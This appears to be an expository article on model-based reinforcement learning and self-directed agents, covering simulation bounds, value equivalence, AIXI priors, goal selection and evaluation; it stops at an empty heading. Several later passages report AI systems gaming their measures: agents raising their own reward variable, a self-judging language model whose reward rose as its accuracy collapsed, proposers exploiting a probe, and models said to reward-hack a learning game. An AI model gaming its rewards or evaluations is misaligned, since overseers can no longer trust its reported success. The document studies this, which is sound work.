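The horizon isn't always so costly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar bound for environments without randomness, in which the factor on errors about the next state is proportional to

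γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γc)).

The number c describes how much one step can magnify the gap between two nearby states, including the effect of the policy's own reaction to the gap. With γ at 0.99, the factor is 9,900 when c is 1 and 196 when c is 0.5. A marble in a bowl is like the second case, because it ends up in the same place even if the estimate of where it started is slightly wrong. If c is 1/γ or larger, the proof gives no bound.

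### Goals that arrive after the learning

In the simulation lemma, the error in the transition probabilities does not depend on rewards, so an agent can learn the probabilities before anyone gives it a goal. This is useful for an agent with many goals. The agent first explores and builds a model. When someone later states a goal as a reward for each state and action, the agent works out a policy without collecting more data. Jin and colleagues studied this approach in 2020 under the name *reward-free exploration*.

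Suppose the agent's model misplaces at most 0.1 percentage points of probability at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Lobel and Parr's bound then implies that the policy that is best in the model loses at most 0.18 out of a possible 10. This holds for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1, including goals nobody had thought of while the agent was exploring.

An agent that doesn't yet know its goal has to explore much more widely. A robot that already knows it has to reach the dock can gather most of its data on the way there, while a robot without a goal has to learn about every place that some later goal might involve. Its predictions can be less accurate for places it can hardly ever reach. If no policy reaches a certain room with a probability above 0.001, being completely wrong about that room can lower the probability of achieving a goal by at most 0.002. A longer horizon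 also takes more data. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the agent needs a model about ten times as accurate to keep the simulation lemma's bound at the same share of the highest possible value. Since the error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, this takes about 100 times as many observations.

This guarantee is nearly the converse of the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which shows that success at many deep goals implies accurate transition probabilities. The two don't combine into an equivalence because, in the worst case, the accuracy inferred from success at deep goals is too low to guarantee success at goals of the same depth. For example, at a goal depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, if a door opens three times in ten, their theorem limits the error in the estimated probability to 0.07. A model that misplaces 0.07 of the probability at each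 step might predict a distribution over 100-step sequences that overlaps with the true one by less than 0.001.

The guarantee also requires the agent to find the best policy in its model, which is often the hardest part. The environment must also stay the same after exploration ends.

### Better models that led to worse control

The simulation lemma assumes a limit on the model's error in every state, but engineers usually train a model to have a small average error over the data they have. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such models control a system better when they predict it better. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions that bring rewards. The paper measured accuracy by log-likelihood, the average logarithmic score of the model's one-step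 predictions.

One study trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a moving cart and 2,400 models of the "half cheetah", a simulated running robot. It compared each model's log-likelihood with the average reward from ten trials of a controller that planned with the model. Models with a higher log-likelihood on data from expert runs tended to produce higher rewards, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states and actions. At least for the pole, the models reached their best reward and their best log-likelihood at very different points in training.

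Lambert and colleagues searched for small changes to a pole model that would lower the controller's reward as far as possible without lowering the model's log-likelihood. They altered only the last layer of the network, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly. The controller's planned actions looked much the same before and after, except for a spike at one moment.

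This altered model was found only by searching for it, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it does show that a model with a good average score can still fail. If a run lasts 200 steps and the pole falls because of one mistaken prediction, that prediction is only one of the 200 averaged into the score. The result is compatible with the simulation lemma because the altered model's error wasn't small in every state.

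One partial remedy is to give more weight in training to data close to an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but results became more variable with larger data sets. Performance fell when the data came from too close to the path, because the controller couldn't handle small deviations. The method also needs an expert path, which an agent facing a new problem doesn't have.

Lambert and colleagues contrast this approach with system identification, an older engineering approach in which engineers try to collect enough data from every part of a system to build one accurate model for any task. A model trained while an agent pursues one task gets most of its data from states on the way to that goal, so it can be good enough for that task but predict poorly elsewhere in the environment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025)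 similarly argues that the mismatch is often acceptable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

### What later work found

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers that propose remedies for this mismatch. Some of the work it cites found that performance improves less and less as accuracy increases. The survey also describes two ways a model with good one-step predictions can fail. Small errors compound when the agent uses the model to look many steps ahead, and the search for a good policy tends to exploit the model's errors.

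Even if a model's errors are random, an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated chance of success will tend to choose one whose chance is overestimated. Suppose 100 actions all have a true success chance of 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent errors of typically 0.05. The action that looks best will have an estimated chance of about 0.63, and the agent will choose it because of that error, even though the estimates are close to the truth on average.

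A later version of the simulation lemma, which Wei and colleagues take from work by Xu and others in 2020, reflects this problem. It needs only a small average error on the data that the agent has collected, but it adds a term that grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data:

|J<sub>M̂</sub>(π) − J<sub>M</sub>(π)| ≤ (√2 γR<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)²) × (√ε<sub>M̂</sub> + 2√ε<sub>π</sub>).

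J is the expected total reward of policy π in the model M̂ or the real environment M, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, ε<sub>M̂</sub> is the model's error and ε<sub>π</sub> is the difference between the policies. Both ε terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log score from using one distribution in place of another. Even if the model is perfect on its own data, an ε<sub>π</sub> of 0.0001 and a discount factor γ of 0.9 give a bound that allows an error of about 2.5 out of 10. To improve, an agent has to change its policy, which weakens the guarantee.

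Researchers have therefore tried to base the model's training on how the agent will use it. One method in the survey weights each simulated sequence of events by its probability in the real environment divided by its probability in the model. If the model makes each of ten steps twice as likely as it really is, the sequence gets a weight of 1/1,024. Because each weight is a product of one ratio per step, the weights of long sequences can vary enormously, which makes the estimates unreliable.

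*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to distinguish real events from the model's simulated ones. The model learns to produce events that the classifier classifies as real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. The algorithm, which follows the bound only loosely, performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks that required difficult exploration.

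*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also argues for changing the training objective. Lobel and Parr's result leaves little room for a tighter analysis of the gap between model and reality, so any improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict accurately.

Wei and colleagues note, however, that learning from single steps is optimal in theory for an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the model and accounts for it when planning. Such an agent could identify which of its 100 estimates were unreliable. The calculation is generally too hard to carry out, so the mismatch may result as much from ignoring uncertainty as from training for accuracy.

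### Getting only the values right

If a model's errors matter only when they affect decisions, one can ask for a model that is correct about just what the decisions depend on. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. Many planning methods evaluate a policy π by repeating a calculation known as a Bellman update,

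T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γv(S′) ],

where A is the action the policy takes in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state and v gives a number to each state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions v, if it gives the same result as the environment in every one of these updates. It can have the wrong transition probabilities as long as the averages of v come out right.

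Say a robot calls an unreliable lift, which takes it to the ground floor with probability 0.5, the first floor with probability 0.3 and the roof with probability 0.2. Its goal is to deliver a parcel, and its chances of doing so from those floors are 1, 0 and 0.5. If it takes the lift, its chance of success is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A model that sets the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 also gives 0.6, as does one that sets them at 0.2, 0 and 0.8. On a graph of all possible models, those that give 0.6 form a straight line between these two, and each serves this goal as well as the true probabilities would.

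Now the robot gets a second goal, watering the plants on the roof, which it can achieve only if the lift takes it there. The true chance of that is 0.2. The true model is the only one on the line that gives this value, so the two goals together determine all three probabilities.

However, the second goal can exclude further models only if its chances of success aren't just the first goal's chances rescaled and shifted by a constant. If its chances from the three floors had been 0.7, 0.2 and 0.45, which are half the numbers for the parcel plus 0.2, every model on the line would have given the same answer, 0.5. This is because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

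In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 free parameters, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 probabilities that add up to 1. Requiring the model to give the correct average of a function over next states, for every action in every state, removes 100 free parameters if those averages don't already follow from earlier requirements. So 19 such functions leave only the true model. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, and that using all of them leaves at most the true model.

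More goals push a model towards the truth if it must give the right *value* for each action, but choosing well requires less than that. If the robot could also take the stairs, with a 0.61 chance of delivering the parcel, any model that puts the lift's chance below 0.61 would lead it to correctly choose the stairs.

A limited model can do better by aiming at the values directly. Suppose the robot's model can't distinguish between the first floor and the roof, and so must give them equal probabilities. The probabilities that best fit the data are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With these, the robot estimates the chance of delivering the parcel by lift as 0.625 and wrongly prefers the lift to the stairs. A model with probabilities of 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267 fits the data less well, but it gives exactly 0.6, and the robot takes the stairs. However, fitting a limited model to one goal can make it less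 useful for others. For the plants, the true chance is 0.2, so the second model's estimate of 0.267 is worse than the first model's 0.25.

Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting a model on three small tasks: crossing four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. In each task, they collected data by acting at random, fitted the model and tested the resulting policy in the real environment. The value-equivalent models largely outperformed those fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the data most probable. The difference was greatest when the models had the least capacity. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, an AI system that plans with a model trained to predict quantities such as values instead of the next observation.

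### When more policies don't reveal the environment

Grimm and colleagues' general result lets v be any function, and most functions have nothing to do with what the agent wants. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers only actual value functions, which give the expected future reward of following a policy. It shows that, for a single reward function, many different models can correctly predict the value of every policy, and proves that a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment.

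For instance, a light in the lift might change colour in a complicated pattern that has no effect on any reward. A model could be completely wrong about the light and still get every policy's value right. If someone later asks the robot to predict the colour, or rewards it for arriving when the light is green, the model is useless for that goal. A single new goal can therefore make it necessary to model the light, which adding more policies for the same goal never does. Zhu likewise says that a world model needn't capture every aspect of the environment, and that what it should represent depends on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

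A model of this kind has to value all policies correctly, or at least all those that don't choose at random. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out even one can break the guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model might give it a low value, and the agent would never choose it. Similarly, an agent that learns only from its own actions may undervalue anything it hasn't tried and so never choose it.

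### A predictor with a limited number of errors

Even an ideal predictor has this problem once it starts to act. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A simplified version for a sequence of zeros and ones shows why it works so well. Each program has a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is its length in bits, and programs are coded so that the weights add up to at most 1. For each possible next digit, the predictor adds up the weights of the programs that are consistent with the data so far and predict that digit, then chooses the digit with the larger total.

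Each time the predictor is wrong, the programs that made the same wrong prediction drop out, and they hold at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose a program of 100 bits generates the sequence. Its weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> never drops out, so the total can't be halved more than 100 times. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 errors, however long the sequence is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the general result that, for any computable sequence of this kind, the number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

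Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the choice of language acts as a *prior*, the probabilities the predictor assigns before it receives any data. A bad choice adds a limited number of errors. For example, if programs in one language can be translated into another by adding 50 bits, switching languages raises the limit on errors by only a fixed number.

Nobody can build this predictor, because no computer could run the calculation. Its main theoretical limitation, according to Legg (2008) in *Machine Super Intelligence*, is that it is passive. Its predictions don't affect what happens next, just as predicting the movements of the planets doesn't change them. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent, AIXI, that chooses actions to maximise its expected future rewards, weighting every computable environment in a similar way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*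 (2025) recounts that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, but this turned out to be false.

### How a bad prior traps the agent

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen level, however small. For example, the policy could be to go right at every junction, even though the corridor robot, which earns a reward each time it docks, would do better by going left.

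Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. The construction adds one more environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ while the robot keeps going right. If the robot ever goes left, ν gives it no reward from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The robot then starts with a belief of about 99 per cent that going left leads to hell.

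Going right can never change this belief. Both ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything the robot sees on that route, so its observations don't favour either. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, going left has an expected value of at most

ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099,

even if the robot thinks it would get the highest possible reward in the absence of hell. Going right has a higher expected value as long as that value is above 0.01. The robot therefore goes right every time, and it is acting rationally given its beliefs.

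AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, so this robot learns how well it does by going right. Its estimate for going left remains badly wrong, but because it never goes left, nobody can check that estimate against an outcome. The robot would therefore get a nearly perfect score for predicting the events it observes.

Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to a game in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. The prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third digit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. The construction doesn't work if the agent cares only about its next reward. Whenever the policy is about to give a wrong answer, such an agent expects no reward from following it, so it risks nothing by giving the other answer.

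The bad prior differs little from an ordinary one. When ε is 0.01, translating a program from the ordinary language into the bad one takes at most 7 extra bits. A change of that size would raise the limit on a passive predictor's errors by only a handful, but the agent may lose reward forever because it avoids the one action that would show it was wrong.

### Choosing a better prior

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out a standard set of weights by looking at how easily programming languages can simulate one another, but no such set exists. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard language still leaves open how to choose that language.

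The trap does not depend on the details of AIXI either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version in which every environment has a twin that behaves the same way along the chosen policy but sends the agent to hell for leaving it. The prior gives each twin much more weight than the original. Leike and Hutter say that any agent that starts with a prior over interactive environments and maximises expected reward is vulnerable if someone can choose the weights freely. They mention a notable exception, which is that an agent converges to optimal behaviour if it can always get back to any state, as in the corridor robot's building, and looks further and further ahead over time. However, its prior must cover only environments of this kind, which excludes hell from the start.

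### Adding exploration

Another reply is to make the agent explore. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds periods of exploration to the usual maximisation of expected reward. Its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero over time, whatever the prior. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter also doubt that a vanishing shortfall is a good standard of success, because an agent can meet it by falling into an inescapable trap, where no policy could do better.

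*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a different method. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, then acts as if it were the real one for long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about before drawing again. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, covering 95 per cent of them takes 299 steps.

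In the corridor, the robot keeps going right on roughly 99 draws in 100. Eventually it draws an environment without hell in which left is better, and goes left. The door is often open, the robot gets its reward, and its belief in hell drops to zero. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in the class. They give no rate of convergence, and expect that concrete rates are impossible for classes this large.

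The result concerns only value from the present onwards, so it ignores what the agent has already lost. To limit the total loss, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, an assumption they call unavoidable. Suppose a robot could be in either of two buildings, and going right gives the same results in both. Going left is better in the first building, but in the second the left-hand corridor contains a shaft from which no robot ever returns. The robot can find out which building it is in only by going left. If it never does, it does as well as possible in the second building but forgoes reward forever in the first.

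## Agents that set their own goals

A robot that can achieve all its goals in the right-hand corridor has no reason to explore the left-hand one. If it sets its own goals, it might go left just to see whether it can reach the end. That would be disastrous in a building with a shaft that robots can't get out of, but in other buildings the robot could learn things nobody has asked it to learn. However, its successes become harder to interpret, because it may have picked goals that take no skill or knowledge.

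### Proposing a goal and trying it

Colas and colleagues describe how an autotelic agent learns as a loop:

1. It observes its situation and picks a goal.
2. It acts, using a goal-conditioned policy.
3. It stores what happened and scores the attempt with its own measure of success.
4. It updates its policy, its way of describing and scoring goals, and its rule for picking the next one.

Failed attempts are useful too. If the corridor robot sets out for the dock and finds the door shut, it has failed to dock, but the same actions would have achieved the goal of finding the door shut. The agent can relabel the attempt with that goal and learn from it as a success, a technique known as hindsight learning.

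Agents differ in how much of their goal-setting they do themselves. The simplest agents choose from a list of goals that engineers wrote and use the engineers' test of success. More advanced agents also learn which goals make sense and how to tell whether they have achieved one. The language-model agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) proposes its own task if the user doesn't give it one, and may change or replace a task the user gives it.

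Colas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *intrinsic motivation*, the drive to explore without outside reward. Knowledge-based motivation depends on prediction. It might, for example, reward an agent for encountering events it predicted badly. Competence-based motivation rewards an agent for achieving goals it has set itself. Researchers have used *learning progress* for both kinds. In the 1990s they rewarded agents for improving their predictions, and in 2007 Oudeyer and Kaplan suggested rewarding agents for getting better at achieving their goals.

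### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent can't practise everything, so it needs a rule for choosing. One option is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty. Another is to pick those on which its success rate is changing fastest. Ideally the agent would know how much it is about to improve, but since it can't observe that, it uses its recent change instead:

ALP(g) = |C<sub>t</sub>(g) − C<sub>t−N</sub>(g)|,

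where C<sub>t</sub>(g) is its estimated chance of achieving goal g now and C<sub>t−N</sub>(g) is the estimate from N updates ago. ALP stands for absolute learning progress.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Success rate now | ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a coin toss correctly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Park straight in the dock | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Drive backwards down the corridor | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
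| Climb the stairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that chooses goals of intermediate difficulty will keep guessing coin tosses, because it will always be right about half the time. A robot that chooses goals in proportion to absolute learning progress (ALP) spends 60 per cent of its time on parking and 40 per cent on driving backwards, a skill it has started to forget. It never tries the stairs, even though it might be able to climb them once it has learned to balance. For this reason, agents that use ALP usually choose some of their goals at random.

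The rule is only as reliable as the robot's estimates of its success rates. If the robot estimates its success from 20 coin tosses in each period, the two rates will differ by about 0.13 on average through luck alone, which is nearly as much as its real progress at parking.

### MAGELLAN

An agent with thousands of goals has very few attempts at each one to estimate its progress from. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to predict its own chance of success, so that practice at one goal also updates its estimates for similar goals.

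The test environment, Little-Zoo, consists entirely of text. The agent sees a scene, which is a list of objects, and an instruction such as "grow lion". Growing a plant takes water, growing a herbivore takes a plant, and growing a carnivore takes a herbivore. If the scene contains no water, the agent can't grow anything. Each goal combines an instruction with a scene, and the full environment has about 20 million goals. In the experiments, 80 per cent of the goals were impossible, 16 per cent involved picking something up, 3.2 per cent growing plants, 0.7 per cent growing herbivores and 0.1 per cent growing carnivores. A set of 25,000 goals therefore included about 25 that involved growing carnivores.

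The agent was a language model with 248 million parameters that learned by trial and error. A second copy of the model, trained on recent results, read each goal and estimated the agent's chance of success. MAGELLAN calculated each goal's absolute learning progress (ALP) by comparing its current estimates with those of an earlier version of itself. The agent then chose goals with probability proportional to their ALP, except for a share chosen at random, which fell from 100 to 20 per cent during training.

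Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing among 25,000 goals, giving each method eight runs of 500,000 attempts. One chose at random. Another kept a separate record for each goal, with an average of only 20 attempts per goal. The third kept a record for each category of goals, as defined by experts, with all the impossible goals in a separate category. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert categories to reach a 90 per cent success rate in all four categories of possible goals. The method with expert categories learned faster because it could rule out all the impossible goals at once.

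The next table shows how well the agents predicted their success at goals they had never practised. Each number is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates over training.

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
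| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

An agent can predict its own performance perfectly because it always fails. The only perfect prediction in the table comes from agents that never learned to grow a carnivore. Their method assigns a success rate of zero to any goal it has no record of, which happened to be correct for carnivores. MAGELLAN's agents did learn to grow carnivores, but their skills didn't carry over perfectly to unseen goals, and Gaven and colleagues attribute the errors in MAGELLAN's estimates to this.

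Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was making progress with carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN carried that estimate over to the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the method that used expert categories. If the agent wasn't making progress on any goals, MAGELLAN had no progress to carry over, and the method with expert categories led the agent to new goals sooner.

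MAGELLAN's agent chooses its goals but doesn't invent them, and the environment determines whether it has succeeded, so its 90 per cent success rate is informative. The experimenters also calculated that rate from a sample of 64 goals per category, so the agent couldn't raise it by practising only easy goals.

### Language models that write their own tasks

Several systems from 2026 invent their own tasks. A *proposer* writes the tasks and a *solver* attempts them, and a single language model can play both roles. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common rule rewards the proposer with 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, as long as s is neither 0 nor 1. This rule has the same weakness as choosing goals of intermediate difficulty. If the task is to guess three coin tosses, the solver succeeds one time in eight and the proposer receives a reward of 0.875, though the solver has learned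 nothing. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer for how its tasks change the solver, which is closer to learning progress.

In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the solver attempts each proposed task eight times to measure how hard it is. The proposer gets no reward for a task if the solver's success can't be checked. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy to earn much reward, so the proposer has to put together longer ones. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) avoids these attempts by using a probe, a small predictor that estimates how useful a task will be from the model's internal activity. But a proposer that learns to score well on the probe may do so by exploiting its errors.

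### Goals that come true by themselves

In Gamez's world of random zeros and ones, an idle agent that adopts every possible pattern as a goal is certain to achieve one of them. Over three steps there are eight patterns, each with a probability of one in eight.

The table compares this agent with three others. The second and third also do nothing, but choose different goals. The fourth can set each digit to the value it wants with 90 per cent reliability, and aims for 111.

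| Goals | Chance that at least one comes true | Average chance per goal | Average after subtracting what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight patterns | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Any pattern except 111 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Any pattern at all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111, with control over the digits | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Scoring each agent by its best goal ranks the skilled agent last, even though it is the only one with any control. Averaging over goals lowers the score of the agent that adopts every pattern, but agents that choose vaguer goals still score higher than the skilled agent. Only the measure in the last column ranks the skilled agent first.

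The average also fails to measure skill if the agent pursues all eight patterns at once. Exactly one of them comes true whatever the agent does, so the average is one in eight even for an agent with complete control. A tester would have to ask for one pattern at a time to detect the agent's skill.

Measuring regret doesn't help here. The idle agents' failure rate is zero on every goal because no policy could have improved their chances. They would satisfy the competence condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem for all these goals without having learned anything.

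Even when an agent has a real choice, letting it set its own goals also limits what an observer can infer about its predictions. If a door opens three times in ten, an observer can estimate that probability by having a robot bet on whether the door will open "at most k" times in ten tries or more than k, and raising k until the robot's choice changes. If the robot sets its own bets and always chooses k = 9, it picks "at most 9" and almost never loses. But that is the better bet for any door that opens less than about 93 per cent of the time, so the observer learns hardly anything from the robot's nearly perfect record.

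### Agents that judge their own success

A program might also increase its own "reward" variable. If the corridor robot earns one point each time it docks, always going left earns it about 44 points in 100 steps. A line of code that adds a point at every step would earn it 100. Subtracting what would have happened anyway doesn't correct this, because the robot caused the increase. The evaluator has to keep its measure of success where the agent can't change it.

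Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens when a language model judges its own answers. The model wrote short Python programs and then tried to predict their output. In some runs, it earned a reward if its prediction matched what the program printed. In others, it gave 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward equal to the share of the 16 that agreed with it, so 16 identical wrong answers earned the full reward.

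The experiment also varied which programs the model could train on. Some runs used a filter that accepted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while the others accepted almost anything. A second version used a tiny programming language in which every program has exactly one answer. The table gives the final accuracy on separate test problems.

| Filter | What the model's rewards depended on | Python (0.14 before training) | Tiny language (0.53 before training) |
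|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | The model's own answers | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | The model's own answers | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the self-judged Python run without a filter, the model's reward rose to nearly 1 within about 200 steps while its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than getting the reward right, since the filter kept training stable with every reward they tried. Without the filter, even true outputs didn't help in Python, because the model wrote programs whose output varied from run to run. In the tiny language, where a program's output can't vary, the source of the reward mattered.

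The filter depends on a Python interpreter, though, so even the most self-reliant of the successful runs had an outside check on which tasks made sense. When the filter in the self-judged runs let through 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the reward the model gave itself stopped tracking its accuracy during training, and the gap between the two grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the test problems held up at that level and collapsed only when the filter let through 40 per cent.

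### Predictions that come true by themselves

Prediction scores have similar problems. Gamez imagines a system that has many internal counters, each going up by one at every step, and predicts them all perfectly. His formula gives very little credit for such simple predictions, but the system earns that credit in every environment. If the counters are worth 0.01 in each environment, they add up to 100 across 10,000 unrelated environments, even though the system has learned nothing about any of them.

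He suggests weighting each internal variable by its connection to the environment, for example by their mutual information. This would remove the counters, but an agent could get around it by keeping a diary, copying each sensor reading into memory and then predicting what the memory will contain one step later. Its predictions would always be right, as varied as the readings, and closely connected to the environment, but they wouldn't forecast what happens next in the environment. The tester would have to decide which variables count, and exclude the diary.

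An agent can also make its predictions more accurate by moving somewhere predictable. This is the basis of the *dark-room problem*, an objection to theories that brains work by minimising prediction error. The best known of these is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Such theories explain action as well as perception. As *Cultivating creativity* describes it, an organism selects actions that produce the least surprising sensory data, and so makes its beliefs come true. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, objects that an organism with only this aim would never leave a dark room.

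*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* sets out the usual reply, that surprise depends on what the organism expects. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to light and 0.1 to darkness at every moment. The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured here in bits.

| Where the animal stays | Entropy of what it sees | Average surprise under its model |
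|---|---|---|
| A room that is always dark | 0 | 3.32 |
| A place that is light 90 per cent of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A room that is always light | 0 | 0.15 |

The dark room is perfectly uniform, but this animal finds it very surprising, so the reply does explain why the animal would avoid it. However, the least surprising place for the animal is a room where the light never goes out. It therefore still ends up somewhere monotonous unless its model also expects variety.

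Another reply builds preferences into the model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* argues that animals act to get the sensations they expect, and that people don't expect to spend long in the dark, although a bat might. It adds that the state with the least free energy depends on whether one assumes the agent has preferences. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* criticises a different answer, that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding something useful outside. It objects that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding darkness.

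Building preferences into an agent's predictions explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it changes what "prediction" means. A robot that expects with probability 0.99 to dock on its next trip will try hard to dock. If it can dock only when a door opens, and the door opens eight times in ten, 0.99 is too high a forecast, and a proper scoring rule would penalise it. In such an agent, low prediction error will tend to go with achieving goals, but only because its goals are already among its predictions.

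Another way to keep an agent out of the dark room is to have it seek learning progress, which is improvement in its predictions. An agent that minimises its prediction error can stay in the dark, and one that seeks out error can watch television static forever. An agent that seeks learning progress will soon leave both, because it has nothing to learn from either.

### Letting someone else set the test

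The simplest remedy is to let an agent choose what to practise and then test it on goals the evaluator has kept back. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing six potions, each with a hidden recipe. In each of 144 rounds, players chose a potion and guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test in which they had to make every potion four times.

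A player who found one recipe and repeated it would get nearly everything right in the free rounds, but only a little over 20 per cent in the test. The 175 human players were right 40 per cent of the time in the free rounds and 64 per cent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people in the free rounds, but their scores dropped significantly in the test. Asking them to reason step by step made the drop smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly everything right in the test.

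Molinaro and colleagues describe the pattern in GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking. That may be too harsh, since nobody had told the players about the test, and repeating a known recipe is a sensible way to brew as many potions as possible. The test does show that a player can score high on self-chosen goals while learning little. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

Colas and colleagues warn that when an experimenter chooses the goals for a test, the test is biased towards what the experimenter thinks is relevant. The agent might have skills that nobody thought to test. It also has to understand the goals it is given, which it may not if it has invented its own way of describing goals.

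### Counting how much an agent can do

Evaluators can measure how much of a goal space an agent has mastered. They need to consider both coverage and success, because a robot that wanders at random may eventually visit every room without being able to reach any of them when asked, while an agent that usually succeeds may only ever try a few easy goals. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that language models tend to propose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones such as subtle metaphors.

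Suppose a robot's possible goals are to reach each of the 100 rooms in a building. One robot tries to reach only 10 of them and succeeds 95% of the time. Another tries 80 and succeeds 60% of the time. The first robot looks better on the goals each robot chooses, but its average success rate over all 100 rooms is 9.5%, compared with 48% for the second.

Scoring an agent across many goals assumes that someone can list the goals and decide how much each one counts. In the Little-Zoo environment, an agent that could only pick things up would achieve 80 per cent of the possible goals but master only one of the four categories, so its score would depend on whether goals or categories are weighted equally. Assigned goals need weights too, but when an agent sets its own goals, the list may also keep growing as it invents more.

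### Comparing with a world without the agent

Subtracting what would have happened anyway dealt with the agents that did nothing. Colas and colleagues describe a 2021 training system that uses a similar idea. It keeps a goal only if the agent rarely scores high on it, the agent usually scores higher than a control policy, and the control policy does badly. A goal that comes true by itself fails the second condition, because the agent does no better than the control policy.

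The evaluator has to be able to run the comparison, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. The evaluator also has to choose a baseline, and no choice is neutral. The corridor robot docks on its next trip with probability 0.8 if it goes left. Its credit for going left is 0.8 if the baseline is an empty building, where nothing docks, 0.1 if the baseline is a robot that chooses a corridor by tossing a coin, and 0 if the baseline is a robot that always goes left.

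### Novelty and learnability

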